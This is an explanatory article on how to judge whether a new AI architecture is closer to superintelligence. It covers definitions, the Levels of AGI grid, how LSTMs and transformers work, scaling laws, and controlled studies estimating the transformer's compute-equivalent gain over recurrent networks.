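# How to tell whether a new AI architecture is closer to superintelligence than earlier ones

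## What "closer to superintelligence" can mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. An AI architecture is the fixed plan of computation inside a neural network, which specifies its layers and how information moves between them. Today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Before that, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Whether a new architecture is closer to superintelligence than earlier ones depends on what "closer" means, and on whether the evidence concerns the architecture itself or only one system built with it.

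### A target with many dimensions

The idea of superintelligence predates the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields and can't, for example, hold a conversation in real time. His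 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Wikipedia, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest."

All of these definitions require a system to exceed human ability by a wide margin across many fields, and none depends on how the system is built. Bostrom explicitly allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. An architecture therefore counts as closer to superintelligence because of what systems built on it can do, not because it is new or resembles a brain.

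That is harder to measure than it sounds. Bostrom conceded that a similar definition in his book was vague, as Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture at Gresham College. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence was more precise about the difficulty in his *review of superintelligence* (2016). He read the definition as a claim of dominance. In the mathematics of optimizing several objectives at once, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Engineers first write down the objectives, such as a car's weight and strength, but Lawrence objected that Bostrom left the objectives for intelligence undefined.

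Suppose two systems are tested in three domains, and the best human scores 100 in each. System P scores 120, 20 and 20, and system Q scores 60, 60 and 60. If we count the domains in which each system beats the best human, P is ahead by one to none. If we average how far each system falls short of the best human, Q is ahead, because it is 40 points short and P is about 53. The ranking therefore depends on how we measure distance from superintelligence. Good's argument is a reason to consider a third measure, which gives special weight to skill at designing machines, because a system that is excellent at that but mediocre at most other things might lead to superintelligence soonest.

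Even within a single domain, a system can be better in more than one way. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5* summarize Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence (human thinking, done much faster), collective superintelligence (many smaller intellects working together) and quality superintelligence (doing intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all). The notes compare this with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

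Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this sort of worry in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence is not a single number either. This reply works well for large gaps, because when one mind is ahead in nearly everything that matters, most reasonable ways of weighting abilities give the same ranking. It helps much less with the comparisons at issue here, between successive AI designs, because each design may be better at some things.

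### Depth against breadth: the Levels of AGI

Most proposed measures track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is loose. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists competing definitions of AGI, including one that requires a system to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

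The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and combines the two in a grid. The paper's placements of example systems in the grid are approximate, and those for chatbots describe them as they were in 2023.

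| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdwork such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
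| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, so a system with a low rating may still do a few things very well. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

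DeepMind's AlphaZero and the ChatGPT of 2023 differ on both axes. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played itself millions of times without any data from human games and beat earlier versions that had already defeated the world's best players. AlphaZero plays better than any human but cannot write a sentence. ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but performed below the median skilled adult on most tasks. On the grid, AlphaZero is one column from superintelligence and ChatGPT is four rows from it. Either can truthfully be called closer, because there is no common measure for comparing rows with columns.

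Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark for the grid and did not specify which tasks should count toward generality or what share of them a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the DeepMind grid has only two settings, narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the grid needs to specify further how percentiles translate into levels, and that no formal procedure governs revisions, so the laboratory that wrote the grid keeps control of it.

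Other measures divide intelligence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used ten cognitive domains from a psychological theory of human abilities and took a well-educated adult as the standard. A second DeepMind group, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed profiling systems across ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, instead of assigning each system a single level. They judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in their coverage of metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

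The two DeepMind schemes use different reference populations, although Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both. The grid ranks a system against adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues rank it against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that writes code as well as the median programmer would be at the 50th percentile on the first scale and far higher on the second.

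Percentiles also can't distinguish between programs that outperform every human. A program slightly better than every human and one vastly better both outperform 100% of people. Percentiles therefore can't show whether a program is superintelligent by Good's definition ("far surpass") or Bostrom's ("greatly exceeds"), since both require a large margin over humans.

### Separating the architecture from the rest of the system

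Everything in the grid is a finished system. Morris and colleagues made it a principle to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, and Burnell and colleagues also stay neutral about mechanism. This is sensible for deciding whether a system has reached some level, but a high placement doesn't show which ingredient produced it.

A developer can raise a model's test score without changing its architecture, by changing its size, training data, pretraining, post-training or harness. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of a text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers, for instance to mathematics problems.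 The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For example, if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures its searching instead. Testing the whole system is right for someone deciding whether to use a product. To test a claim about an architecture, however, researchers need to swap the architecture and hold everything else fixed.

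### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

Both kinds of network first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. If the text so far is "The dogs near the gate," then "were" is a good prediction for the next token and "was" is a bad one, because the subject is "dogs."

An LSTM works through the tokens in order and carries along a running memory, the cell state *c*, whose length never changes. At each token it combines the token's vector with its own previous output *h* and computes three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, known as gates. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory stays. The input gate *i* sets how much of the new content *g* enters, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the memory passes into the new output. In the form now standard, with multiplication entry by entry:

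c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here *t* is the token's position in the sequence, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the output h_t to compute a probability for every possible next token. After processing "gate," it still has the information that the subject was plural only if that information survived partial overwriting at "near," "the" and "gate." This is easy over a few words, but over several pages a memory of fixed length has to hold whatever may matter later.

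A transformer keeps a vector for every token. In the version that language models use, each layer computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update the token at position *i*, the layer multiplies its query with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), summing over all m ≤ i

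where *d* is the length of the key vectors. It then adds up the values of those tokens in proportion to the weights. This operation is attention. At "gate," some layer might give "dogs" a weight of 0.7, and the plural then arrives in one step, however many words lie between. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the network also needs information about each token's position. A small network next processes each position separately, the following layer repeats the whole procedure, and the last layer's vector at "gate" yields the probabilities for the next token.

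The difference matters most in training. An LSTM needs its output at the 999th token before it can compute the output at the 1,000th, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes at least 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are free. Engineers can run many passages in parallel, but each passage still takes as many steps. In a transformer, a layer needs only the vectors from the layer below. The training text is already complete, so the layer can update all 1,000 positions at once, while a mask blocks each position from using later tokens. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and hardly at all on the length of the passage. Graphics processors are well suited to this because they perform thousands of operations simultaneously.

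Attention requires much more computation for longer passages. Each attention layer processes about 500,000 pairs of positions for a passage of 1,000 tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A trained transformer also loses the advantage of parallel work when it writes new text, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

### Loss, compute and the scaling law

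Comparing architectures fairly requires measuring both the resources they use and the results they achieve. The usual measure of resources is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. FLOP counts miss part of the benefit of parallel training, because two designs can use the same number of operations while one finishes in a week and the other takes months.

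Results are usually measured by pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not train on. The error for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The weaker model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step, and the better model's is about 2.5. Loss and perplexity are comparable between models only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

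As developers spend more compute, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve, and a simple version is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ)

In this formula, the loss *L* at training compute *C* is a floor *E* that no amount of compute removes, plus an excess that shrinks as compute grows. The constant *A* sets the initial size of the excess, and the scaling exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it shrinks. The excess shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.1, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the excess, and halving the excess takes roughly a thousand times more compute. The formula assumes that the developer uses each compute budget well, with a sensible balance between parameters and data.

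A single score cannot represent an architecture, because a transformer can have a million parameters or a trillion, and its loss differs at every size. An architecture is a family of models, one for each amount of compute. Its losses form a curve, and the curves of two architectures may cross. The table gives the losses of two invented designs with the same floor, E = 1.5.

| Training compute (units of 10^18 FLOP) | Design X (A = 2.0, γ = 0.10) | Design Y (A = 2.4, γ = 0.12) |
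|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.96 |

A laboratory that tested both designs at 1 unit of compute, or even at 1,000, would choose X. The curves cross at about 9,100 units, and beyond that X needs an increasing multiple of Y's compute to match it. Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction, when a new design performs well at a size that nobody will use. Researchers have fitted such curves to both LSTMs and transformers. Each fit covers only the range of compute that somebody has tried, and extending it beyond that range is a forecast.

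### Level, efficiency and limits

"Closer" can now take three distinct senses, and each calls for its own evidence.

*Closer in level* means scoring higher now. The evidence is results on a broad set of tests, with human scores for comparison and questions that the developer has not seen. People usually mean this when they call a new model a step toward superintelligence, but the scores measure the whole system, not the architecture alone. If a system with a new architecture also had ten times the training compute and a better harness, its lead may not come from the architecture at all. A score also gives only one point on a curve, which is not enough to determine the rest of the curve.

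*Closer in efficiency* means reaching a given score with less compute or data. To test for this, researchers must train both designs on the same data at several compute budgets and compare the whole curves. They can report the result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old design needs more compute to match the new one. If two designs share E = 1.5 and γ = 0.1, and the new one lowers A from 2.0 to 1.8, the gain is (2.0/1.8)^10, or about 2.9, at every scale. If the new design has a larger exponent γ, the gain grows with scale, so it becomes harder and harder for the old design to catch up by using more compute. A larger exponent would be much stronger evidence of a real difference in kind, but it is also harder to establish, because small errors in a fitted exponent become large ones when researchers extend the curve a thousandfold. Both results measure loss, and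 lower loss counts as progress toward superintelligence only to the extent that it brings the abilities the definitions require.

*Closer in limits* means that the new design is free of a barrier that stopped the earlier one at any size. One such barrier would be a higher floor *E* for the old architecture on the same text. Average loss can easily miss a barrier, though, because the tasks that expose it may be rare in ordinary writing. The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that no network of the old design, however large, can solve some class of problems. Researchers also have to show that the new design learns to solve those problems in practice, since training may not find suitable parameters even if they exist, and they need a reason to think that a superintelligence must be able to solve them. Even a correct proof about the bare network may not apply to the whole system, because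 the harness may remove the barrier by letting the model write out intermediate steps or run a program.

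## How the transformer compares with the recurrent networks it replaced

The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017, is the only past architecture change in language modelling that researchers can measure well. Anyone can still train both designs on the same text and compare their scaling curves. Published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the switch range from about 7 to 352. Much of that disagreement makes sense if the gain varies with compute.

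### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Suppose the two designs share the same floor *E*, so that they differ only in the excess loss above it. With compute *C*, the old design's excess is a·C^(−α) and the new design's is b·C^(−β). If a laboratory trains the old design with compute *C*, the new one reaches the same loss with some other amount C′, where

b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is *C* divided by C′:

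G(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, *C* is raised to the power zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as compute increases, as long as both formulas hold.

The invented designs X and Y from the previous section show how this works. X has a = 2.0 and α = 0.10, and Y has b = 2.4 and β = 0.12, with compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. The formula then becomes G(C) = 0.219 · C^(1/6), so the gain grows with compute even though Y's design stays the same. At 1 unit the gain is 0.22, which means Y is less efficient than X and needs about 4.6 times as much compute to match it. The gain is 0.69 at 1,000 units, 2.2 at a million, and 6.9 at a billion.

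The size of the gain also depends on which design's compute we hold fixed. G(C) is the factor by which the new design reduces the compute needed to match an old model trained with *C*. To match a new model trained with *C*, the old design needs (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1) times as much compute. The two factors are close for X and Y at a million units, 2.2 and 2.6, but far apart for LSTMs and transformers at today's scales.

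### The MIT experiments

The most direct measurement comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), they trained three families of small models on C4, a public collection of web text. The families were a standard single-layer LSTM, a modern transformer, and a transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same tokenizer, passages of 128 tokens and 40 training tokens per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters) separately for each family.

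The group subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute C from 10^16 FLOP up. The excess loss was 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, 74.9 · C^(−0.089) for the 2017-style transformer and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the modern one. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, while the LSTM's is clearly smaller in magnitude.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. These are all weak models, since a loss of 4.4 is a perplexity of about 80, but the gap widened as the target loss fell. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of notable models in later years, and estimated gains of about 77 times at 2017 compute and 352 times at 2023 compute (which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP).

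The next table applies the two formulas above to the published fits for the LSTM and the modern transformer. The values are approximate, especially in the last row, because the published coefficients are rounded.

| Compute *C* (FLOP) | Times less compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with *C* | Times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with *C* |
|---|---|---|
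| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 360 | 3,600 |

The published figures of 77 and 352 belong with the right-hand column. The second is far below 3,600 because it comes from comparing the LSTM with the 2017-style transformer and assuming that developers divided their compute badly between parameters and data. Under the same two conditions, the rounded fits give roughly 380.

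The second adjustment concerns a training recipe, not an architecture. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study, recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and only a little on more text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model the team trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. Like the gain from the transformer, this saving grows with scale, even though it does not come from a larger exponent.

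The other changes they tested had small effects. Normalization steps keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and moving them from after each block to before it gave a gain of 1.87 times. A newer training algorithm (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) gave 1.67 times, a better way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a different activation function gave 1.17. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Together, such changes gave a gain of less than 10 times.

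If their separate gains multiplied, the four differences between the modern and the 2017-style transformer would give a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where the engine might run worse than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

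Altogether they estimate a gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM at 2023 compute. This includes a factor of 2, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict over a decade.

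### How much the extrapolation can bear

The measured part of this result is fairly reliable. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits all three families closely, and the transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with an independent study that found 0.092 to 0.106. The LSTM exponent has not been checked this way, because very few people have published scaling laws for LSTMs.

The extrapolation is much weaker. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the lines to about 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The direction of the result stayed the same, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for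 most of the gain, but the figure of 352 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

There are also reasons to think that a better-configured LSTM would have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues first trained an LSTM with dropout, following a well-known recipe from 2017, and got a loss of 6.5. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Without it, the loss was 5.9. They concede that other untested settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent, and they point out that the field needed years to work out how to scale transformers. They also traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time during training, which makes it harder for an LSTM to learn connections between distant words.

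Using a single layer made sense at the sizes they tested, where two layers did worse, but it is harder to justify at 10^22 FLOP. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, an Amazon study of speech models, found that LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. The widest LSTM in the MIT experiments had 384 units, so one layer was about right. By the same rule, an LSTM several thousand units wide should have ten or more layers, so extending the single-layer trend to that size describes a badly designed network. The comparison also leaves out LSTMs with attention, which researchers had been building for several years before 2017, mainly for translation. Those hybrids were stronger than the plain LSTMs used in the comparison.

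Using passages of only 128 tokens probably helped the LSTM, because its fixed memory should cause the most trouble in long passages. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) later reported training a redesigned LSTM with up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, but that design came after the transformer, so it is weak evidence about the networks the transformer replaced.

### Earlier comparisons

The idea that the two designs scale differently predates the MIT experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers on web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers of the same size did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect of a fixed-length memory. Because the study compared models by number of parameters, it does not give a compute-equivalent gain. It also found that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide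 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Most design changes that leave attention in place seem to have similarly small effects, which fits the small gains the MIT group found for later components.

Droppo and Elibol compared the designs by compute. They trained each network on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next short stretches of sound. As compute grew, the excess loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving the excess loss took about 64 times more compute with an LSTM and about 34 times more with a transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the curves crossed, as those of X and Y do.

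A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.9 in the speech study and about 6.9 in the MIT experiments. The speech models used stacks of layers with modern connections between them, so the speech result does not depend on a single-layer LSTM. This makes the speech study the best supporting evidence for a difference in exponents, even though its task was not text.

Droppo and Elibol found the same loss floor, 0.306, for the LSTM and the transformer, and thought this hinted that the floor comes from the data. Gundlach and colleagues found that a floor near 1.9 fit all their model families. Judged by average loss, the transformer is closer to superintelligence because it is more efficient, with a larger scaling exponent, but neither study found a barrier in the LSTM that the transformer removes.

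Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained translation systems of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. They found that one exponent described how loss fell with data at a fixed model size for all the systems, including one with an LSTM, so a constant factor of extra data could make up for a worse architecture. This can be consistent with the other studies, which varied compute, because two designs can learn equally fast from additional examples and still differ in how much they gain from additional size. Also, the LSTM only wrote the translation, while a transformer read the original sentence. Bansal and colleagues warned that the finding might not hold for very different classes of architecture.

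The lowest estimate of the transformer's gain comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a scaling law to published results for 231 language models rather than training new ones. In this law, a given amount of parameters and data becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they called this extrapolation naive and noted that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in their data.

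For the transformer, they estimated a gain of 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is much lower than 352 mostly because they assumed that a transformer lowers the excess loss by the same percentage at every scale. That amounts to assuming equal exponents, so the estimate hardly changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. They also tried letting the exponents change, which predicted the results of held-out models about as well, so we can't tell from the historical record which assumption is right. That takes controlled experiments, which is the main reason to prefer the MIT study despite its tiny models.

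(Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold estimate for the transformer. In the preprint of March 2024 that number, given as 61, is a result by Hernandez and Brown for English-to-French translation, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example.)

The 3,360-fold gain found by Gundlach and colleagues is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold total. They suggest that the remaining difference may come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents. But they disagree with the usual reading of the 22,000-fold figure. If most of the gain depends on scale, algorithms did not become thousands of times more efficient for everyone. A university group that trains small models has seen perhaps a twentyfold improvement, and a large laboratory has seen the rest because it was also buying more computers.

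Ho and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They attribute 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to more parameters and 21% to better algorithms. Comparing only the two models' scores would therefore credit the new architecture with gains that came from size. However, they add that their method could understate the transformer's importance if the architecture was what made it practical to use so much more compute. This is plausible because the transformer's most obvious advantage is parallel training, which counting FLOP ignores.

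### Progress depends on the reference

When an architecture's advantage over an older one grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same design but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the average growth for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, their efficiency is always twice as high, so its growth is 0%.

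Both figures are correct. The first is high because each year's model is further along a curve that diverges from the LSTM's. No one invented anything after the first year, but somebody who plotted the figure would see steady exponential progress in algorithms and might expect the next design to continue the trend. Even if we were certain that the trend would continue, we wouldn't know whether next year's design will improve on this year's.

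This matters for claims that AI designs are approaching superintelligence at some rate. An efficiency trend has to be measured against a named design, and when the question is whether a new architecture is an advance, that design has to be the best current one at the same compute. By that standard, progress since 2017 looks uneven, with one large change, an important correction to the training recipe, and many small improvements. The record does not show whether later designs have changed the exponent again, or how much of the apparent progress came from better data, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better algorithms.

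### Whether the transformer stood out at the time

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI applications had historically depended relatively little on single key insights. If so, progress toward very capable AI should be gradual and visible in trends. When Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the essay with Christiano in September 2021, he offered the transformer as a counterexample because he thought it had been the key to text prediction.

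One reader replied with scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text that researchers had used for years to compare language models. The best scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014, and they kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models appeared. The reader allowed that progress might have been somewhat faster after 2017, because the short record before then made a change hard to see.

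The observation is fair, but the Penn Treebank is too small for a good comparison. Jonathan Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) gives its size as about 900,000 words of training text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla scaling recommends, that is enough for a network of only 45,000 parameters. Larger networks have to train on the same text repeatedly, and their success depends on how well they avoid memorizing it. If an architecture's advantage is that it makes better use of more compute and data, a benchmark this small will hide most of that advantage. WikiText-103, a newer benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, has over a hundred times as much text.

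Ho and colleagues used a broader set of results, from both benchmarks, to test whether progress had sped up after any particular year. The difference before and after was very pronounced when they split the data at the start of 2017, but slight when they split it at other years. They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and that they had too little data, particularly from before 2017, to rule out a smaller one.

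The gain was easier to see in translation, the task the transformer was designed for. The 61-fold saving in training compute that Hernandez and Brown found was for translation, compared with a recurrent system from 2014. But even in translation, the size of the gain depended on the comparison. Christiano read the original transformer paper as showing a gain of about 100 times for German and 10 times for French. Another reader recalculated the gain from the paper's table of training compute and got results ranging from no gain to more than 300 times.

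Christiano was right that the usual trend line showed no obvious break. The change could still have been large, because the trend line tracked the best published score on a fixed test, while the transformer's advantage was that it improved faster with scale. The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. The transformer was a modest improvement at the scale of 2017's experiments and, if the fitted exponents are even roughly right, a very large one at the scale of 2023's.

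A better slope is hard to notice in small experiments because it has little effect over a short range of compute. Suppose two designs have the same excess loss, 3.0, at some small amount of compute, and their exponents are those of the MIT group's LSTM and modern transformer. With ten times more compute, the excess falls to 2.57 for the LSTM and 2.42 for the transformer. That difference of 0.15 is a quarter of what the MIT group gained by removing dropout from an LSTM, so a researcher could reasonably attribute it to a luckier choice of settings. With a hundred thousand times more compute than at the start, the excesses would be 1.39 and 1.03, and a difference of 0.36 would be hard to overlook.

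Gundlach and colleagues conclude that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, as the transformer did in the speech study. Laboratories test most ideas at small scale and drop those that perform worse, so they may already have discarded such a design. Researchers could also overrate today's candidates, such as looped models, which pass a text through the same layers several times. A clear advantage at small scale may be only a constant factor, or may disappear at larger scales. Researchers are less likely to mistake a lucky setting for a better exponent if they compare two designs over a wider range of amounts of compute and tune them with more equal effort.

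## Whether designs since the transformer scale better, and how much is owed to data

Several recent designs reach a lower loss than the standard transformer with the same training compute. In the best controlled comparisons of 2025 and 2026, the compute-equivalent gain is mostly between 1.1 and 2, which is small next to the gain from replacing the LSTM. One group found that its design's gain grows slowly with compute, although there is a theoretical argument that such growth should not happen. Over roughly the same years, better training data seems to have helped small models more than better design did.

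### What the newer designs change

In a standard transformer, which is dense, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model keeps attention the same, but each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. This design can store far more parameters without doing more computation per token. One model in *SMELT* (2026), a scaling study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has 192 experts per layer and uses 8 of them at a time.

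State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace attention with a memory of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, keeps its memory in a matrix *S*. For each token it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, much as attention does, then updates the memory and reads from it:

S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t · k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

Here *I* is the identity matrix, α and β are numbers between 0 and 1, and *k* has length 1. The last term of the first line stores the value *v* under the key *k*, so a later query similar to *k* retrieves something close to *v*. The bracket multiplies what the memory already held under that key by 1 − 2β, which can weaken it, erase it or reverse its sign. The factor α makes the whole memory fade.

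α, β, *k* and *v* come from the layer below, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the network's own previous output. Because of this, and because the old memory enters the formula linearly, a graphics processor can combine many updates at once, so these networks keep most of the transformer's advantage in training speed. They also need much less memory to read long texts. In one 7-billion-parameter configuration, the matrices in a Gated DeltaNet layer hold about 0.55 million numbers however long the text is, while a full attention layer stores about 268 million for a text of 32,000 tokens.

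Hybrids combine recurrent and attention layers, typically with several recurrent layers for each attention layer. Looped transformers keep attention but run the same block of layers more than once with the same parameters.

### Recurrent networks and hybrids at equal compute

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* is the largest comparison of a purely recurrent design with the transformer. The group behind it, which includes Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same web text. The xLSTMs had a lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute, over a compute range of more than four orders of magnitude.

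The likely reason is that xLSTM is cheaper to run, not that it learns more per parameter. Among the best models at each budget, loss depended on the number of parameters in almost the same way for both designs. But attention is expensive on the passages of 8,192 tokens that the group used, so the same budget pays for a larger xLSTM than transformer. The advantage grew with longer passages. (The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token would have hidden all this, because it ignores the cost of attention. The group counted the operations in full.)

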